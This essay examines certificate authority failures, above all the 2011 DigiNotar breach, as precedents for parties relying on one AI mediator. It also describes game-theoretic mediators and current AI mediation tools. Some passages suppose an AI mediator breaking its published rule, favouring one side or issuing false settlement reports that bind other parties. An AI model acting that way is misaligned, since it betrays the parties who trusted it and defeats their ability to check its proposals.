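# Certificate Authority Compromises as Precedents for Relying on One AI Mediator

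## What certificate authorities and mediators are trusted to do

A certificate authority is an organisation that checks who controls a name on the internet, usually a website's domain, and signs a certificate stating that a given cryptographic key belongs to that name. Browsers, phones and other software accept the certificate automatically. If an authority signs a false certificate because of a break-in, an error or neglect, an outsider can pose as a website, even to people who have never heard of that authority. In the best-known case, in 2011, an intruder at the Dutch authority DigiNotar issued hundreds of false certificates.

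A mediator does a related job for agreements. In game theory, the mathematical study of strategic choice, a mediator is a trusted third party that receives the players' information, or their right to choose, and then recommends actions to them or acts for them. AI systems now do some of this work in real disputes. If many agreements came to rely on one such system, a single fault could undermine many of them at once. The failures of certificate authorities are documented, but applying their lessons to AI mediators is an inference whose value depends on how similar the two roles are.

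Certificate authorities and mediators both serve parties who want to deal with each other but cannot check something the deal depends on. A bank's customer cannot tell from the incoming data whether the machine at the other end belongs to the bank. Neither firm in a dispute can tell what the other would settle for, or whether the other will keep its side of a bargain. A third party that both sides rely on can supply what is missing. A certificate authority supplies the fact that a particular key belongs to a particular name, while a mediator supplies a proposal or an action, which is much harder to check.

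### One visit to a bank's website

Certificates depend on pairs of keys, which are in effect very long numbers. Software generates the two keys together. The owner keeps the private key secret, and anyone may have the public key. To sign a document, the owner's software computes a short string, called the signature, from the document and the private key. Anyone with the public key can check that the signature fits the document, and the check fails if even one letter of the document changes. If the keys are long enough, nobody knows a practical way to work out the private key from the public one.

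A valid signature proves that the holder of a certain private key signed the document, but it doesn't prove who that holder is. A stranger can generate a pair of keys and claim that they belong to a bank. Certificates are meant to prevent this kind of impersonation. The bank generates its own pair and sends the public key to a certificate authority. The authority checks that the applicant controls the bank's domain, for instance by asking the applicant to put a particular file on the site, and then signs a certificate that contains the domain name, the public key and an expiry date.

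When a customer opens the bank's website, the server sends this certificate. The browser checks that the name in it matches the address the customer asked for and that it has not expired. Then the browser checks the signature, usually in more than one step. An authority signs its own root certificate and normally keeps the matching private key offline because so much depends on it. It rarely uses that key, and does so to sign intermediate certificates, which authorize other keys to sign website certificates from day to day. So the server sends the intermediate certificate as well. The browser uses the public key in the intermediate certificate to check the signature on the bank's certificate, and the public key in the root certificate to check the signature on the intermediate one.

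This chain of trust ends at the root store, the list of authorities that the browser or operating system accepts without further checks. The customer has almost certainly never looked at this list. A root certificate is trusted because a root program, the body that maintains the list for Mozilla, Chrome, Microsoft or another software maker, has included it, not because a higher authority has signed it.

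Certificates are public and anybody can copy one, so the server must also prove that it holds the bank's private key. It does this by using the key to sign some data from this particular connection. The two machines then agree on a fresh secret key and use it to encrypt everything they send each other after that.

Suppose an attacker, perhaps someone running a café's wireless network, attempts interception, which means getting between the customer and the bank and posing to each as the other. If the attacker forwards the bank's genuine certificate, the last check fails because the attacker lacks the bank's private key. If the attacker uses a home-made certificate, the browser shows a warning because the certificate's chain does not lead to any authority in the root store. But if an authority in the root store has signed a certificate that ties the bank's name to the attacker's key, every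 check succeeds. The attacker then completes one encrypted connection with the customer, opens another to the bank, and reads or alters whatever passes between them.

A false certificate alone does not let an attacker intercept traffic. Between February 2024 and August 2025, the Croatian authority Fina issued twelve certificates for 1.1.1.1, an internet address that belongs to the network company Cloudflare, without Cloudflare's permission. Cloudflare's *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025) lists what else an attacker would have needed: the certificate's private key, victims whose software trusted Fina, and a position from which to intercept their traffic. Microsoft's root store included Fina by default, while those of Apple, Android, Mozilla and Chrome did not. Cloudflare found no evidence that anyone had misused the certificates, but acknowledged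 that it cannot reliably detect interception close to the user.

A certificate authority has a narrow job. It doesn't need the bank's private key, take part in the connection, or see the customer's password. Software relies on it for one kind of statement, and the danger comes from how much the software then does based on that statement.

### How a mediator makes cooperation possible

The standard illustration of a mediator uses the prisoner's dilemma. Two players each decide whether to cooperate or defect, without knowing what the other will do. In the version Rozenfeld and Tennenholtz use in *Group Dominant Strategies*, each player gets 4 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 6 and the cooperator gets 0. A player gets more by defecting whatever the other does (6 instead of 4, or 1 instead of 0), so two rational players both defect and get 1 each,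 although they would have got 4 each by cooperating.

Add a mediator with a published rule. If both players delegate their choice to it, it cooperates for both. If only one delegates, it defects for that player. Each player now has three options, and the payoffs are as follows, with the row player's first:

| | Cooperate | Defect | Delegate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 4, 4 | 0, 6 | 0, 6 |
| Defect | 6, 0 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
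| Delegate | 6, 0 | 1, 1 | 4, 4 |

An equilibrium is a set of choices from which no player gains by departing alone. If both players delegate to the mediator, each gets 4. If one switches to defecting, the mediator defects for the other, and the player who switched gets 1. A player who switches to cooperating without the mediator gets 0. Delegation by both is therefore an equilibrium. Delegating is also safe for a player who doubts the other, because it never does worse than defecting. Either choice yields 1 against a defector and 6 against a cooperator, but against a player who delegates, delegating yields 4 and defecting yields 1.

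Both players might still defect on their own, since neither gains by being the only one to delegate. In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) prove that mediation can sustain cooperation in a wide class of games, but that universal defection remains an equilibrium. To cooperate through a mediator, the players have to expect each other to use it, and they have to use the same one. If two mediators follow the same rule and each player delegates to a different one, each mediator detects only one delegation and defects, so the players get 1 apiece. This is an inference from the example, and mediators that communicated with each other would avoid the problem, but it suggests why players might come to rely on whichever mediator others already use.

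Everything above assumes that the mediator keeps to its rule. *Strong Mediated Equilibrium* (Monderer and Tennenholtz, 2006) defines a mediator as a reliable entity that behaves in a way fixed beforehand and cannot force anyone to use it. Because the theory assumes reliability, it explains little about what happens when a mediator is unreliable. In the table, a mediator that broke its rule after both players had delegated could cooperate for one and defect for the other, leaving the first with 0 and the second with 6.

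The freedom to refuse is the players' main protection, and designers can strengthen or weaken it. Ivanov, Zisman and Chernyshev (2023), in *Mediated Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, trained software agents and a mediator together by trial and error. When the mediator maximised only the total payoff, agents sometimes declined to use it, so the researchers added constraints that made delegating worthwhile for each agent. They also varied how long a delegation lasted. Longer commitments gave the mediator more power to improve the result but gave agents fewer chances to leave.

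When a mediator serves more than two players, its threat to punish anyone who refuses to delegate can also harm the players who trust it. McAleer, Dennis and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Social Welfare While Preserving Autonomy via a Pareto Mediator*, give the example of a restaurant-booking platform that punishes one customer for refusing to delegate by sending everybody else to that customer's restaurant, making the evening worse for all of them. Their alternative, the Pareto mediator, changes the delegating players' actions only when this leaves none of them worse off. In their simulations, when the mediator misjudged what the players wanted, players stopped delegating and results returned to roughly what they had been before. This safeguard is reassuring, but it works only for players who can tell that the mediator is serving them badly.

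McAleer and colleagues also describe a weaker mediator, which recommends an action to each player but lets the player decide whether to take it. Most AI systems that now work between human parties resemble this type.

### AI mediators in use and in experiments

An AI mediator is an AI system that helps parties reach or carry out an agreement by receiving their positions and proposing or executing terms. This definition excludes negotiating for one party, coaching a negotiator and supporting a negotiating team, which MIT Sloan's *4 seats AI can occupy at the negotiating table* also separates from mediation. In those roles the AI works for one side, and the other side has no reason to trust it.

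One commercial example is Dyspute.ai's Adri, whose second version appeared in January 2026. According to LawNext's *Dyspute.ai Launches Adri V2, a 24/7 Asynchronous AI Mediation Platform* (2026), each party has a separate intake chat and corrects a summary, which then goes to the other party. Adri drafts the first settlement proposal from both chats. The parties accept or reject it, and can give confidential reasons that shape later rounds. Mediation Magazine's *MedAItion* adds that the first proposal is non-binding and that Adri does not estimate how a court would rule. But Adri holds information about each party that the other party does not have, far more than a certificate authority receives about a bank and its customers.

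Hale and Gratch (2026), in *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes*, tested such a system in an experiment where 164 people played an online seller in a dispute over a basketball jersey, against a buyer played by a language model. Some had no mediator, some had a novice human mediator and some had an AI mediator built on OpenAI's GPT-5. Both kinds of mediator could see how much each side valued a refund, an apology and the removal of bad reviews. The AI suggested a trade-off at 38% of the points where it could have spoken, while the humans did so at 7%. Talks broke down in 47% of the AI-mediated disputes, 58% of the human-mediated ones and 54% of those without a mediator, differences small enough to be due to chance. There was weak evidence, just short of the usual statistical threshold, that the AI helped the two sides find more joint value when their priorities differed.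 Because the human mediators were novices, the experiment doesn't show how the AI would compare with a trained professional.

AI mediators can serve groups too. Briman, Shapiro and Talmon (2025), in *AI-Generated Compromises for Coalition Formation*, simulate a mediator that drafts compromise texts, such as clauses of a community's constitution. It offers each draft to coalitions, whose members vote on whether to merge in support of it. Their model assumes the mediator knows every member's ideal text.

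Arbitration resembles mediation, except that the third party decides instead of proposing. The American Arbitration Association and its international division (AAA-ICDR) launched an AI arbitrator on 3 November 2025 for construction disputes decided on documents alone. Both parties must opt in, according to Dominic Sinnott of the law firm Gowling WLG, and the system drafts an award. AAA-ICDR says a human arbitrator then revises the draft where needed and authorises it.

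Full delegation, as in the prisoner's dilemma above, has so far gone furthest in simulations with AI players. Tewolde and colleagues had six language models, since superseded, play four social dilemmas. On a scale from 0 (everyone defects) to 1 (everyone cooperates), the models averaged 0.07 on their own and 0.70 with a mediator whose rule they had proposed and voted for. Ng and Shen (2026), in *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies*, ran a barter market of 18 AI traders and found that mediation worked best of eight arrangements. The strongest attack by hostile traders cut the honest traders' gains by 13.3% but did not collapse the market. However, the mediator was a neutral part of the simulation software, so the study did not test what happens when the mediator itself is bad.

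In both simulations, the mediator was a short rule that every player could read beforehand. But when a language model drafts settlements, nobody can predict from its instructions what it will propose in a given dispute, even if those instructions are public, and a party that receives a slanted proposal may have nothing to compare it with.

### Three ways in which reliance concentrates

Thousands of websites get their certificates from the same authority, and thousands of disputes could go through the same AI mediator. A fault in such an intermediary can affect all of them at once, although those who use it have chosen it and can in principle leave.

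An intermediary can also have power over a relationship between parties who never chose it. Cloudflare got its certificate for 1.1.1.1 from DigiCert, but another authority, Fina, could still sign a certificate for that address. Any software that had Fina in its root store and made no further checks would have accepted it. Cloudflare could not have protected itself by changing supplier, because the makers of its users' software decided whether to trust Fina. An authority can have this power even if it has few customers.

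The mediator of game theory can harm parties that don't use it, since it may defect against them, but it cannot act in their name. An AI mediator would come closer to a certificate authority's position if other software accepted its reports that a party had agreed to something. For example, a payment system might release money whenever the mediator reported a settlement. A false report could then bind a party that had never used the mediator. This is a conjecture about how people might build such systems, and none of the AI mediators described above works this way.

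Finally, intermediaries that look separate may share one component. Ten mediation services with ten different owners could all pass their clients' statements to the same language model, and a party that switched services would meet the same flaw again. The experiment by Hale and Gratch is a small example of how readily this happens. It used four different OpenAI models, one to write the mediator's messages, a smaller one to decide when to intervene, a third to play the buyer and a fourth to rate the emotions in the transcripts. Because the models were different, a flaw in one was not necessarily present in the others. Before a client could ask whether a commercial service shares a flaw with others, the client would have to know which model the service uses and who else uses it.

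## The DigiNotar breach, from intrusion to bankruptcy

DigiNotar began in 1998 as a venture of Dutch notaries. By 2011 it was selling ordinary website certificates, "qualified" certificates for electronic signatures as valid as handwritten ones, and certificates for PKIoverheid, the scheme that secured electronic dealings with the Dutch government. Vasco Data Security, a Chicago company, bought it in January 2011 for $13.1 million, according to Computerwoche's *DigiNotar dies from certificate hack caper*.

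Most of the public evidence about the breach comes from Fox-IT, a Dutch security company that DigiNotar hired on 30 August 2011. *DigiNotar Certificate Authority breach* (Prins, 2011) presented Fox-IT's preliminary findings after less than a week's work. *Black Tulip* (Hoogstraaten, Prins and colleagues, 2012) gave the final account the following August, after the team had copied disks from 265 of DigiNotar's systems. Where the two reports differ, the later one rests on much more evidence, though the team again worked to a deadline and left some machines unexamined.

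### From a public web server to the signing keys

On 17 June 2011 an intruder broke into two of DigiNotar's public web servers, which ran outdated software with known security flaws. Neither server could sign certificates. DigiNotar had divided its network into 24 segments and kept the signing servers in a protected one with no direct connection to the internet. Hoogstraaten and colleagues judged that this layout matched good practice, but DigiNotar did not strictly enforce the boundaries between segments. The firewall between them had 156 rules, many of which made exceptions for particular traffic. The intruder took over machines in the office network between 17 and 29 June, and reached the protected segment on 1 July by relaying connections through compromised machines.

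Physical security was much tighter. To reach the signing servers, employees had to pass several electronic doors, type a PIN and place a hand on a scanner. These controls did not protect the servers from someone coming in over the network. Prins found that all the signing servers belonged to one administrative group, so a single username and password gave access to all of them, and the password was weak enough to find by trial and error. Some of the intruder's tools were so well known that antivirus software would normally have detected them, but the servers his team examined had none installed.

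Full control of all eight signing servers did not give the intruder DigiNotar's private keys, which were stored in a separate device that produced signatures when a server requested them. An employee had to switch each key on with a smartcard and a PIN, but some keys stayed on all the time because the servers used them to sign regular lists of revoked certificates (those DigiNotar had cancelled before they expired). The intruder could therefore obtain signatures without possessing a key. Two employees normally had to approve each application, but they did so in other software before it reached the signing server, so a request that started on the server itself skipped their approval.

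### The 531 known false certificates

The intruder first tried to produce certificates on 2 July and succeeded on Sunday, 10 July. Shortly after 1 p.m. that day, a DigiNotar server issued a certificate valid for every address ending in google.com, including Gmail's. By midnight the intruder had 283 false certificates. The intruder produced another 124 on 18 July and 124 more on 20 July, apparently duplicates of the 18 July batch, bringing the total to 531.

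The 531 known false certificates carried only 53 different names. Forty-six were names of websites, and 344 of the certificates carried one of these. They included Google, Facebook, Twitter, Skype, Yahoo, Microsoft's update service and the Tor Project, which makes software for browsing anonymously, as well as the American, British and Israeli foreign intelligence services. The other 187 certificates bore the names of rival authorities, such as Thawte and VeriSign. These looked especially dangerous because, if any were intermediate certificates, the intruder could have used them to issue more false certificates without DigiNotar. Hoogstraaten and colleagues found that none of the certificates they recovered could be used this way, but they could not rule out that the intruder had made others that could.

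### What DigiNotar knew in July

DigiNotar had an automatic test that compared the certificates it had issued with its administrative records. The test had stopped working, and when it resumed on 19 July it found certificates that nobody at DigiNotar had meant to issue. According to Prins, staff revoked 128 certificates at once, 129 more on 21 July and another 75 on 27 July. The total of 332 equals the number of false certificates that Fox-IT later recovered from DigiNotar's databases. The match suggests that staff revoked the false certificates they could find in the databases and missed 199 that had left no record there. One of the 199 was the Google certificate that an attacker used in August.

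On 20 July staff also found a message from the intruder in a file on one of the signing servers. An outside security firm reported on 27 July that the intruder had gained administrative control of the public web servers and two of the signing servers. The next day DigiNotar discovered that somebody in Iran had checked whether one of the false certificates was still valid. By the end of July, the company knew that an outsider had made certificates for some of the world's most popular websites.

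DigiNotar believed it had contained the incident and told neither the browser makers nor the Dutch government. It went to the police only on 5 September. Suppliers of PKIoverheid certificates were contractually required to report serious incidents to Logius, the agency that ran the scheme, according to *De zaak 'DigiNotar'* (Dirkx, 2012), a review for the government's internal audit service.

DigiNotar may have kept silent even longer. On 5 September, the cabinet told the lower house of parliament in writing that DigiNotar had detected a break-in on 19 June (Tweede Kamer, *Informatie- en communicatietechnologie (ICT)*, 2011). Hoogstraaten and colleagues, who had DigiNotar's incident reports and interviews with those involved, date the detection to 19 July. Even by their later date, nearly six weeks passed before the government heard of the problem, and the report did not come from DigiNotar.

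### How status checks revealed the interception

Large-scale interception began on 4 August. Investigators could reconstruct it from the logs of the server that DigiNotar used to answer queries about revoked certificates. When a browser receives a certificate, it may send the certificate's serial number to the authority that issued it. The authority's server replies "good", "revoked" or "unknown", and logs the time, the serial number and the internet address that sent the query. A false certificate from DigiNotar triggered the same query as a genuine one, so when an attacker posed as Google, DigiNotar's server logged the query from the victim's browser.

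Hoogstraaten and colleagues examined about 27 million such queries from 1 May to 30 August. For the false Google certificate, they found 654,313 "good" replies to 298,140 different addresses. About 95% of the queries came from Iran, and four Iranian network operators accounted for 60%. Most of the foreign addresses in a sample belonged to services that route users' traffic through another country, so the investigators concluded that the victims were almost exclusively people in Iran. Prins had earlier reported about 300,000 addresses, more than 99% of them in Iran, a difference that does not affect the conclusion.

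The number of victims is much less certain than the number of addresses. A whole office may share one address, while one person may use several. Some older browsers sent no queries. *Operation Black Tulip*, from the European Union's network security agency, ENISA, adds that an attacker could have blocked or faked queries. The true figure could therefore be well above or below 300,000.

DigiNotar's server replied "good" because the technical standard called for that reply whenever the authority had no record of a serial number. In effect, "good" meant only that the certificate was not on the list of revoked ones. The server gave that reply for this certificate more than 650,000 times, although the check was supposed to protect users from bad certificates. On 1 September, on Fox-IT's advice, DigiNotar changed the server to answer "revoked" for any serial number missing from the company's records.

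To use the certificate, the attacker also had to divert people's traffic. Hoogstraaten and colleagues thought the attacker had most likely planted false entries in the servers that translate website names into internet addresses, so that a browser looking for Google connected to the attacker's machine instead. Such entries expire, which would explain why the queries rose in bursts and then suddenly fell. But the investigators could not be sure without detailed knowledge of Iran's networks.

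The attacker could have read people's email and captured their passwords or the cookies that keep users logged in. Either would have let the attacker return to an account later, read old messages and documents, and reset the owner's passwords for other services. Revoking the certificate did not invalidate any passwords or cookies already collected, and Prins advised all users in Iran to log out and preferably change their passwords. The logs record whose browsers received the false certificate, but not what the attacker read or did afterwards.

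The attacker may have used certificates in names other than Google's. The log also contained between 1 and 231 queries for each of eight other serial numbers that matched no known certificate. These queries may have come from tests or much smaller attacks.

### The warning that exposed the false Google certificate

On 28 August a Gmail user in Iran wrote on a Google support forum that the Chrome browser had blocked Gmail. (Prins and the cabinet date the warning to 27 August.) Chrome had an extra check, known as pinning, that accepted only certain keys or authorities for Google's websites, and DigiNotar was not an accepted authority. A browser without pinning would have displayed the page as secure.

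Discovery therefore depended on luck. The attacker had chosen a Google site, some of the victims were using Google's Chrome browser, and one of them reported the warning in public. Even so, discovery came more than three weeks after the large-scale interception began. Chrome's special check for Google's sites would not have caught the false certificate for Yahoo, and the public logs that website owners can now search for false certificates did not exist yet.

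Germany's computer emergency team, Cert-Bund, saw the forum post and alerted its Dutch counterpart, Govcert, around midday on 29 August. Govcert contacted DigiNotar, which revoked the certificate that evening. In one passage Prins dates the revocation to 29 July, which must be a slip because he gives the August date elsewhere in the same document.

In their first public statements, DigiNotar and its owner, Vasco, played down the damage. DigiNotar said it had overlooked a single certificate and that government websites were not at risk, according to IEEE Spectrum's *DigiNotar Certificate Authority Breach Crashes e-Government in the Netherlands*. Vasco expected the effect on DigiNotar's website certificate business to be "minimal".

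### Why nobody could list every false certificate

A certificate authority needs a certificate's serial number to revoke it. DigiNotar's logs recorded the name on each certificate but not its serial number. The serial numbers were in a separate database, where the intruder had deleted records. For 198 of the 531 false certificates, investigators had a name but no serial number. They also found 236 serial numbers they could not match to any certificate. One of these belonged to the Google certificate, and it survived only in a deleted file that Fox-IT recovered.

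Most of the unmatched serial numbers probably belonged to the 198 certificates, since 203 of the numbers came from the server that had issued those certificates. The other 33 were on servers whose logs contained no sign of false certificates, including two on the server that issued qualified and government certificates. These 33 could have resulted from software faults, abandoned requests, or undetected false certificates.

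The logs could not settle the question, because DigiNotar had kept them on the servers that the intruder controlled. A missing entry did not show that no false certificate had been issued, though an entry might be evidence of one. The device that held the private keys kept its own log, but switching the device off erased it, and this had happened before Fox-IT arrived. Prins had said that the logs on the server for government certificates showed no sign of deletions, but the final investigation found that logging there had stopped for about eight hours on the night of 1 to 2 July, presumably because the intruder had turned it off.

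Investigators had recognised the 531 false certificates by their conspicuous names, such as those of foreign intelligence services, so they might have missed one for an ordinary Dutch company. DigiNotar's software may also have been able to copy a genuine certificate and change only its key. If so, even a certificate dated before the break-in could be false.

Hoogstraaten and colleagues therefore concluded that the number of false certificates was impossible to verify. Prins had written in 2011 that he had no indication of more than 531. The intruder might have misused any of DigiNotar's signing keys except the one for retail payment terminals, whose smartcard had reportedly stayed in a vault throughout. All other certificates from the compromised servers had to be withdrawn, including the tens of thousands that were probably genuine.

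### A government that depended on the same company

The usual remedy in such a case is distrust, a root program's decision to stop accepting an authority's certificates. Browser makers could protect people in Iran this way with little disruption to most of the world. But in the Netherlands, DigiNotar's certificates secured the login system for government websites, the registration of vehicles and property, and exchanges with the tax office. A person who sees a browser warning can at least look for another way to do business, but computers that exchange data automatically may fail to connect. The cabinet warned parliament that abrupt distrust could cause serious disruption of this kind.

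The government learned only gradually that its own certificates might be affected. On 30 August DigiNotar told Govcert that the break-in had affected only its own-brand certificates, and officials repeated this to users of PKIoverheid certificates. On Friday 2 September Fox-IT reported that it could not rule out false government certificates too. The cabinet activated its national crisis organisation that afternoon. That night the interior minister, J. P. H. Donner, announced that the government no longer trusted DigiNotar and could not guarantee the reliability of its own websites. He told the Tweede Kamer on 6 September that even 2% uncertainty had been enough to treat the certificates as wholly unreliable.

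On 3 September, with Vasco's agreement, the government took over the running of certificate systems at DigiNotar, a company it had just declared untrustworthy. *Evaluatie van de rijkscrisisorganisatie tijdens de DigiNotar-crisis*, a review of the crisis by the justice inspectorate (Inspectie Veiligheid en Justitie), explains the reasoning. Officials wanted to revoke certificates in an orderly way while users moved to other suppliers. They also feared that software makers might otherwise distrust every PKIoverheid certificate, including those from suppliers that nobody had attacked.

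Microsoft planned to block DigiNotar's certificates in Windows on Tuesday 6 September. The officials in charge expected to lose the public's trust if they called the certificates safe and Microsoft then blocked them, but calling them unsafe could itself cause the disruption they feared. They asked Microsoft for a delay. Microsoft hesitated because other software makers were already acting and it did not want to fall behind. On Monday morning it agreed to make the update optional in the Netherlands until 13 September, when it would become automatic. Computers elsewhere received the automatic update on the 6th. The delay left Dutch users exposed to false certificates for an extra week, a risk the cabinet accepted when it had no sign of misuse in the Netherlands.

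Officials needed the week partly because they did not know who depended on DigiNotar. Dirkx found that the government had no list of which bodies used which PKIoverheid certificates, or for what, and had to compile one during the crisis. Lawyers alone had about 13,000 certificates to replace. Seven teams of specialists went to help struggling municipalities. By 6 September the government could announce that the public login system was safe again for existing users.

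The automatic update on 13 September caused little disruption. In its second letter to the Tweede Kamer, the cabinet reported problems with the online services of a few municipalities. The bar association had already gone back to exchanging paper with the courts, and some organisations had blocked the update to gain more time. A new system of on-board computers for taxis, which was to use DigiNotar certificates, faced a delay of about six months. Dirkx credits quick decisions and good cooperation, but also some luck, since the worst news came on a Friday and left a weekend for emergency work.

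### The end of DigiNotar

The Dutch authorities disagreed about how quickly to act. OPTA, the telecoms regulator, also supervised qualified certificates. Its *Besluit beëindiging registratie certificatiedienstverlener* (2011) ended DigiNotar's registration as of noon on 14 September and gave the company two weeks to revoke the qualified certificates it had issued. The interior ministry had wanted a controlled migration, and several affected parties, including other public bodies, took OPTA to court. The justice minister later described to the Tweede Kamer the special measures that had allowed the land registry, notaries and bailiffs to keep exchanging data after the 28 September deadline.

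DigiNotar filed for bankruptcy on 19 September, and a court in Haarlem declared it bankrupt the next day, just over three weeks after the forum post. *Hacked Dutch Internet company declared bankrupt* (2011) reported that Vasco assured its customers the incident did not affect Vasco's core technology. Most DigiNotar certificates still in use lost their validity on 1 November, but the tax office kept some of its own after adding other security measures and accepting the remaining risk.

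### What is known about the attacker

Hoogstraaten and colleagues leave open whether one person or several broke into DigiNotar and whether the same people carried out the interception, but they found links between the two. The intruder normally hid behind relay machines but once, for a few seconds, apparently connected to DigiNotar without the usual relay, revealing the address of a broadband subscriber in Iran. Someone at the same address checked the status of the false Yahoo certificate less than two hours after its creation. The first three queries about the Google certificate came from another Iranian address, which had also connected to the compromised web server. These traces make it likely that the intruder worked from Iran, and that whoever intercepted the traffic was the intruder or had dealings with them.

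The message that staff found in July contained a phrase that had also appeared after an attack on the certificate authority Comodo in March 2011. The phrase alone is weak evidence, since anyone who had read about that attack could have copied it. But in September someone using the name ComodoHacker claimed responsibility for the DigiNotar breach and published a program signed with the Google certificate used in the interception. Signing it required access to the matching private key, but this does not prove that the person acted alone or personally carried out the break-in.

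Other claims have less support. The same hacker said he had broken into four more authorities. The Dutch crisis team treated one of these break-ins, at GlobalSign, as real, and GlobalSign temporarily stopped issuing certificates. Some commentators blamed the Iranian government because the victims were Gmail users in Iran. When a member of the Tweede Kamer asked whether the Dutch government would confront Iran, the cabinet replied that it was still investigating who was involved. The public evidence does not establish who ordered the attack or whether any state took part.

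### ENISA's analysis

ENISA blamed DigiNotar's failure to report the attack promptly, its poor security and the design of web encryption itself. Some details in ENISA's short analysis do not match the final investigation. It mentions false certificates for "hundreds of websites", but Fox-IT found 46 website names. It also mentions almost two months of eavesdropping, but the large-scale interception lasted 25 days.

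The chronology supports ENISA's point about late reporting. Large-scale interception began 16 days after DigiNotar found the first false certificates. DigiNotar could not have revoked the Google certificate in July, because it had no record of that certificate. But if browser makers had known of the break-in, they could have distrusted DigiNotar altogether before the attack began, and up-to-date browsers would then have rejected the false certificate. At the time, European law required only telecoms companies to report such breaches. ENISA also repeats claims by a Dutch politician and a security expert that the delay endangered or even cost lives in Iran, but gives no evidence of its own.

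DigiNotar had failed to take basic precautions despite passing regular audits. Dirkx found that the government bodies responsible for oversight relied heavily on the auditor, who never made surprise visits. The most recent audit dated from March 2011, three months before the break-in, and OPTA had not yet asked to see the result. A later inquiry, which the cabinet summarised for the Tweede Kamer, criticised DigiNotar's management but found no single defect in the certificate schemes that would explain the failure. The Dutch Safety Board examined the customers' side and, according to Computable, concluded in June 2012 that some public bodies had inadequate digital security and that their leaders were too remote from the subject.

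ENISA also criticized the design of the certificate system as a whole. Browsers accepted certificates from about 600 authorities, so the system was only as secure as the weakest of them. Users could not choose a safer authority, which gave websites little reason to pay for one. ENISA wanted browsers to show a clear warning whenever an authority failed to confirm that a certificate was valid. This warning would not have helped Gmail users in August 2011, because DigiNotar's server did confirm the false certificate. ENISA also suggested that websites tell browsers which authority they use, which is closer to the check that exposed the false certificate.

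Since DigiNotar could not list the false certificates, ENISA saw no remedy except removing the company from every browser. It doubted that this would work for a larger authority. Comodo had about a quarter of the world market when attackers obtained false certificates through it in March 2011, and removing it would have cut off legitimate websites worldwide. ENISA wrote that authorities of that size were arguably "too large to fail". Even for DigiNotar, which was far smaller, the Dutch government had to ask for an extra week before the removal.

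## Why one authority can forge the identity of any website

Google had not chosen DigiNotar to vouch for its websites, yet most browsers accepted DigiNotar's false certificate for google.com. They did so because browsers let almost every authority in their root stores sign certificates for any domain name. *Analysis of the HTTPS Certificate Ecosystem* (Durumeric, Kasten and colleagues, 2013) gives the example of a German university. If the university controls a trusted signing certificate, a certificate it signs for google.com is technically as valid as one that Google signs for itself.

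On a first visit, a browser has only the site's name, the certificate and the root store, none of which shows which authority the site's owner hired. It therefore accepts a valid certificate for the site from any authority in the root store. This lets owners change authorities or use several at once without telling anyone, but it also leaves an owner who has carefully chosen one authority exposed to all the others.

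### How intermediates and cross-signing add keys

More keys have this power than a root store lists. An intermediate certificate generally has the full signing power of the root above it, and an authority can issue one to another organisation. Durumeric and colleagues scanned the public internet 110 times between June 2012 and August 2013 and found 1,832 trusted signing certificates controlled by 683 organisations. More than 80% of these organisations were not commercial authorities. They included libraries, museums, religious institutions and over 130 companies and banks. Nobody published a list of intermediates at the time, so researchers learned of one only when they found it in use.

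Authorities now have to disclose much more. Mozilla's root store policy covers every unrevoked intermediate that leads to one of its roots and is technically able to issue working website or email certificates. The CCADB policy (2026) requires authorities to record certain information in a database that several root programs share, and to keep it up to date. But it can still be hard to tell who controls a key. *Reliability of "Subordinate CA Owner" Field*, a 2025 discussion, lists intermediates recorded under Apple's name below a DigiCert root and under a Shanghai authority's name below a Polish one, and questions how reliable such entries are.

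Cross-signing adds keys in another way. If authority A signs a certificate containing authority B's name and public key, software that trusts A will accept whatever B signs with that key, even if B is missing from the software's root store. This helps new authorities, which may otherwise wait a long time for root programs to admit them. Let's Encrypt, a non-profit authority that launched in 2015, depended on a cross-signature from the established authority IdenTrust for more than five years, according to *The Boon and Bane of Cross-Signing* (Hiller, Amann and Hohlfeld, 2020).

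Hiller and colleagues examined more than seven years of traffic from universities and research networks and found that cross-signing sometimes extended trust beyond what root programs had approved. Mozilla never admitted the US government's certificate system to its root store, but in 2015 IdenTrust and VeriSign each cross-signed one of the system's intermediates, which further cross-signatures linked to many others. As a result, many programs that relied on Mozilla's list accepted certificates from a large part of the government's system.

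Cross-signing can also keep an authority's certificates working after a root program has withdrawn its trust. Mozilla and Google stopped accepting new certificates from the authority StartCom in late 2016. In April 2017 another authority, Certinomis, cross-signed a StartCom intermediate, which let StartCom issue working certificates again for about six months. Hiller and colleagues found only 11 affected certificates in their data. DigiNotar also had a cross-signature from Entrust, valid until August 2013. The main browser makers blocked it in 2011, but programs that copied their root lists without their separate blocklists could have kept accepting DigiNotar's certificates for almost two more years.

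### The chance that at least one authority fails

A simple formula shows how the risk grows with the number of authorities. Suppose there are n authorities, each with probability p of being compromised in a given year, and that their failures are independent. One authority gets through the year safely with probability 1 − p, and all n do so with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance of at least one compromise is therefore

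1 − (1 − p)^n.

If each of 100 authorities has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being compromised in a given year, the chance that at least one is compromised is 1 − 0.999^100, or about 9.5% a year and 63% over ten years. These inputs are illustrative. Nobody can measure an authority's chance of compromise directly, partly because some break-ins never come to light.

The formula also shows how little one authority's care achieves. If a site's own authority became perfectly secure, 99 risky ones would remain, and the yearly chance of a compromise would fall only from 9.5% to 9.4%. Halving the risk at every authority, or removing half of the authorities from the root store, would bring it down to 4.9%. But a single careless authority can add a lot of risk. If one of the 100 had a 5% chance of compromise and the rest stayed at 0.1%, the total would rise to 14%.

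Real authorities are not fully independent, because some use the same software and some run signing systems for others. If failures tend to occur together, years with at least one compromise are rarer than the formula predicts, but more authorities fail in those years. The formula also predicts compromises, not interceptions. It would describe a group of AI mediators only if each could bind parties who had never chosen it.

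### Forgery and disruption

Any trusted authority can sign for any name, so the danger of forgery does not depend on an authority's market share. In the Root Causes podcast episode *The Size of the CA Is Not the Size of the Risk*, Tim Callan compares authorities to doors that can all let an attacker in equally well, however rarely anyone uses them. His co-host Jason Soroko imagines an authority whose first certificate is for the wrong domain. A government could use that single certificate to spy on its whole population. The danger does depend on which root stores include the authority, as Fina's certificates for Cloudflare's address showed.

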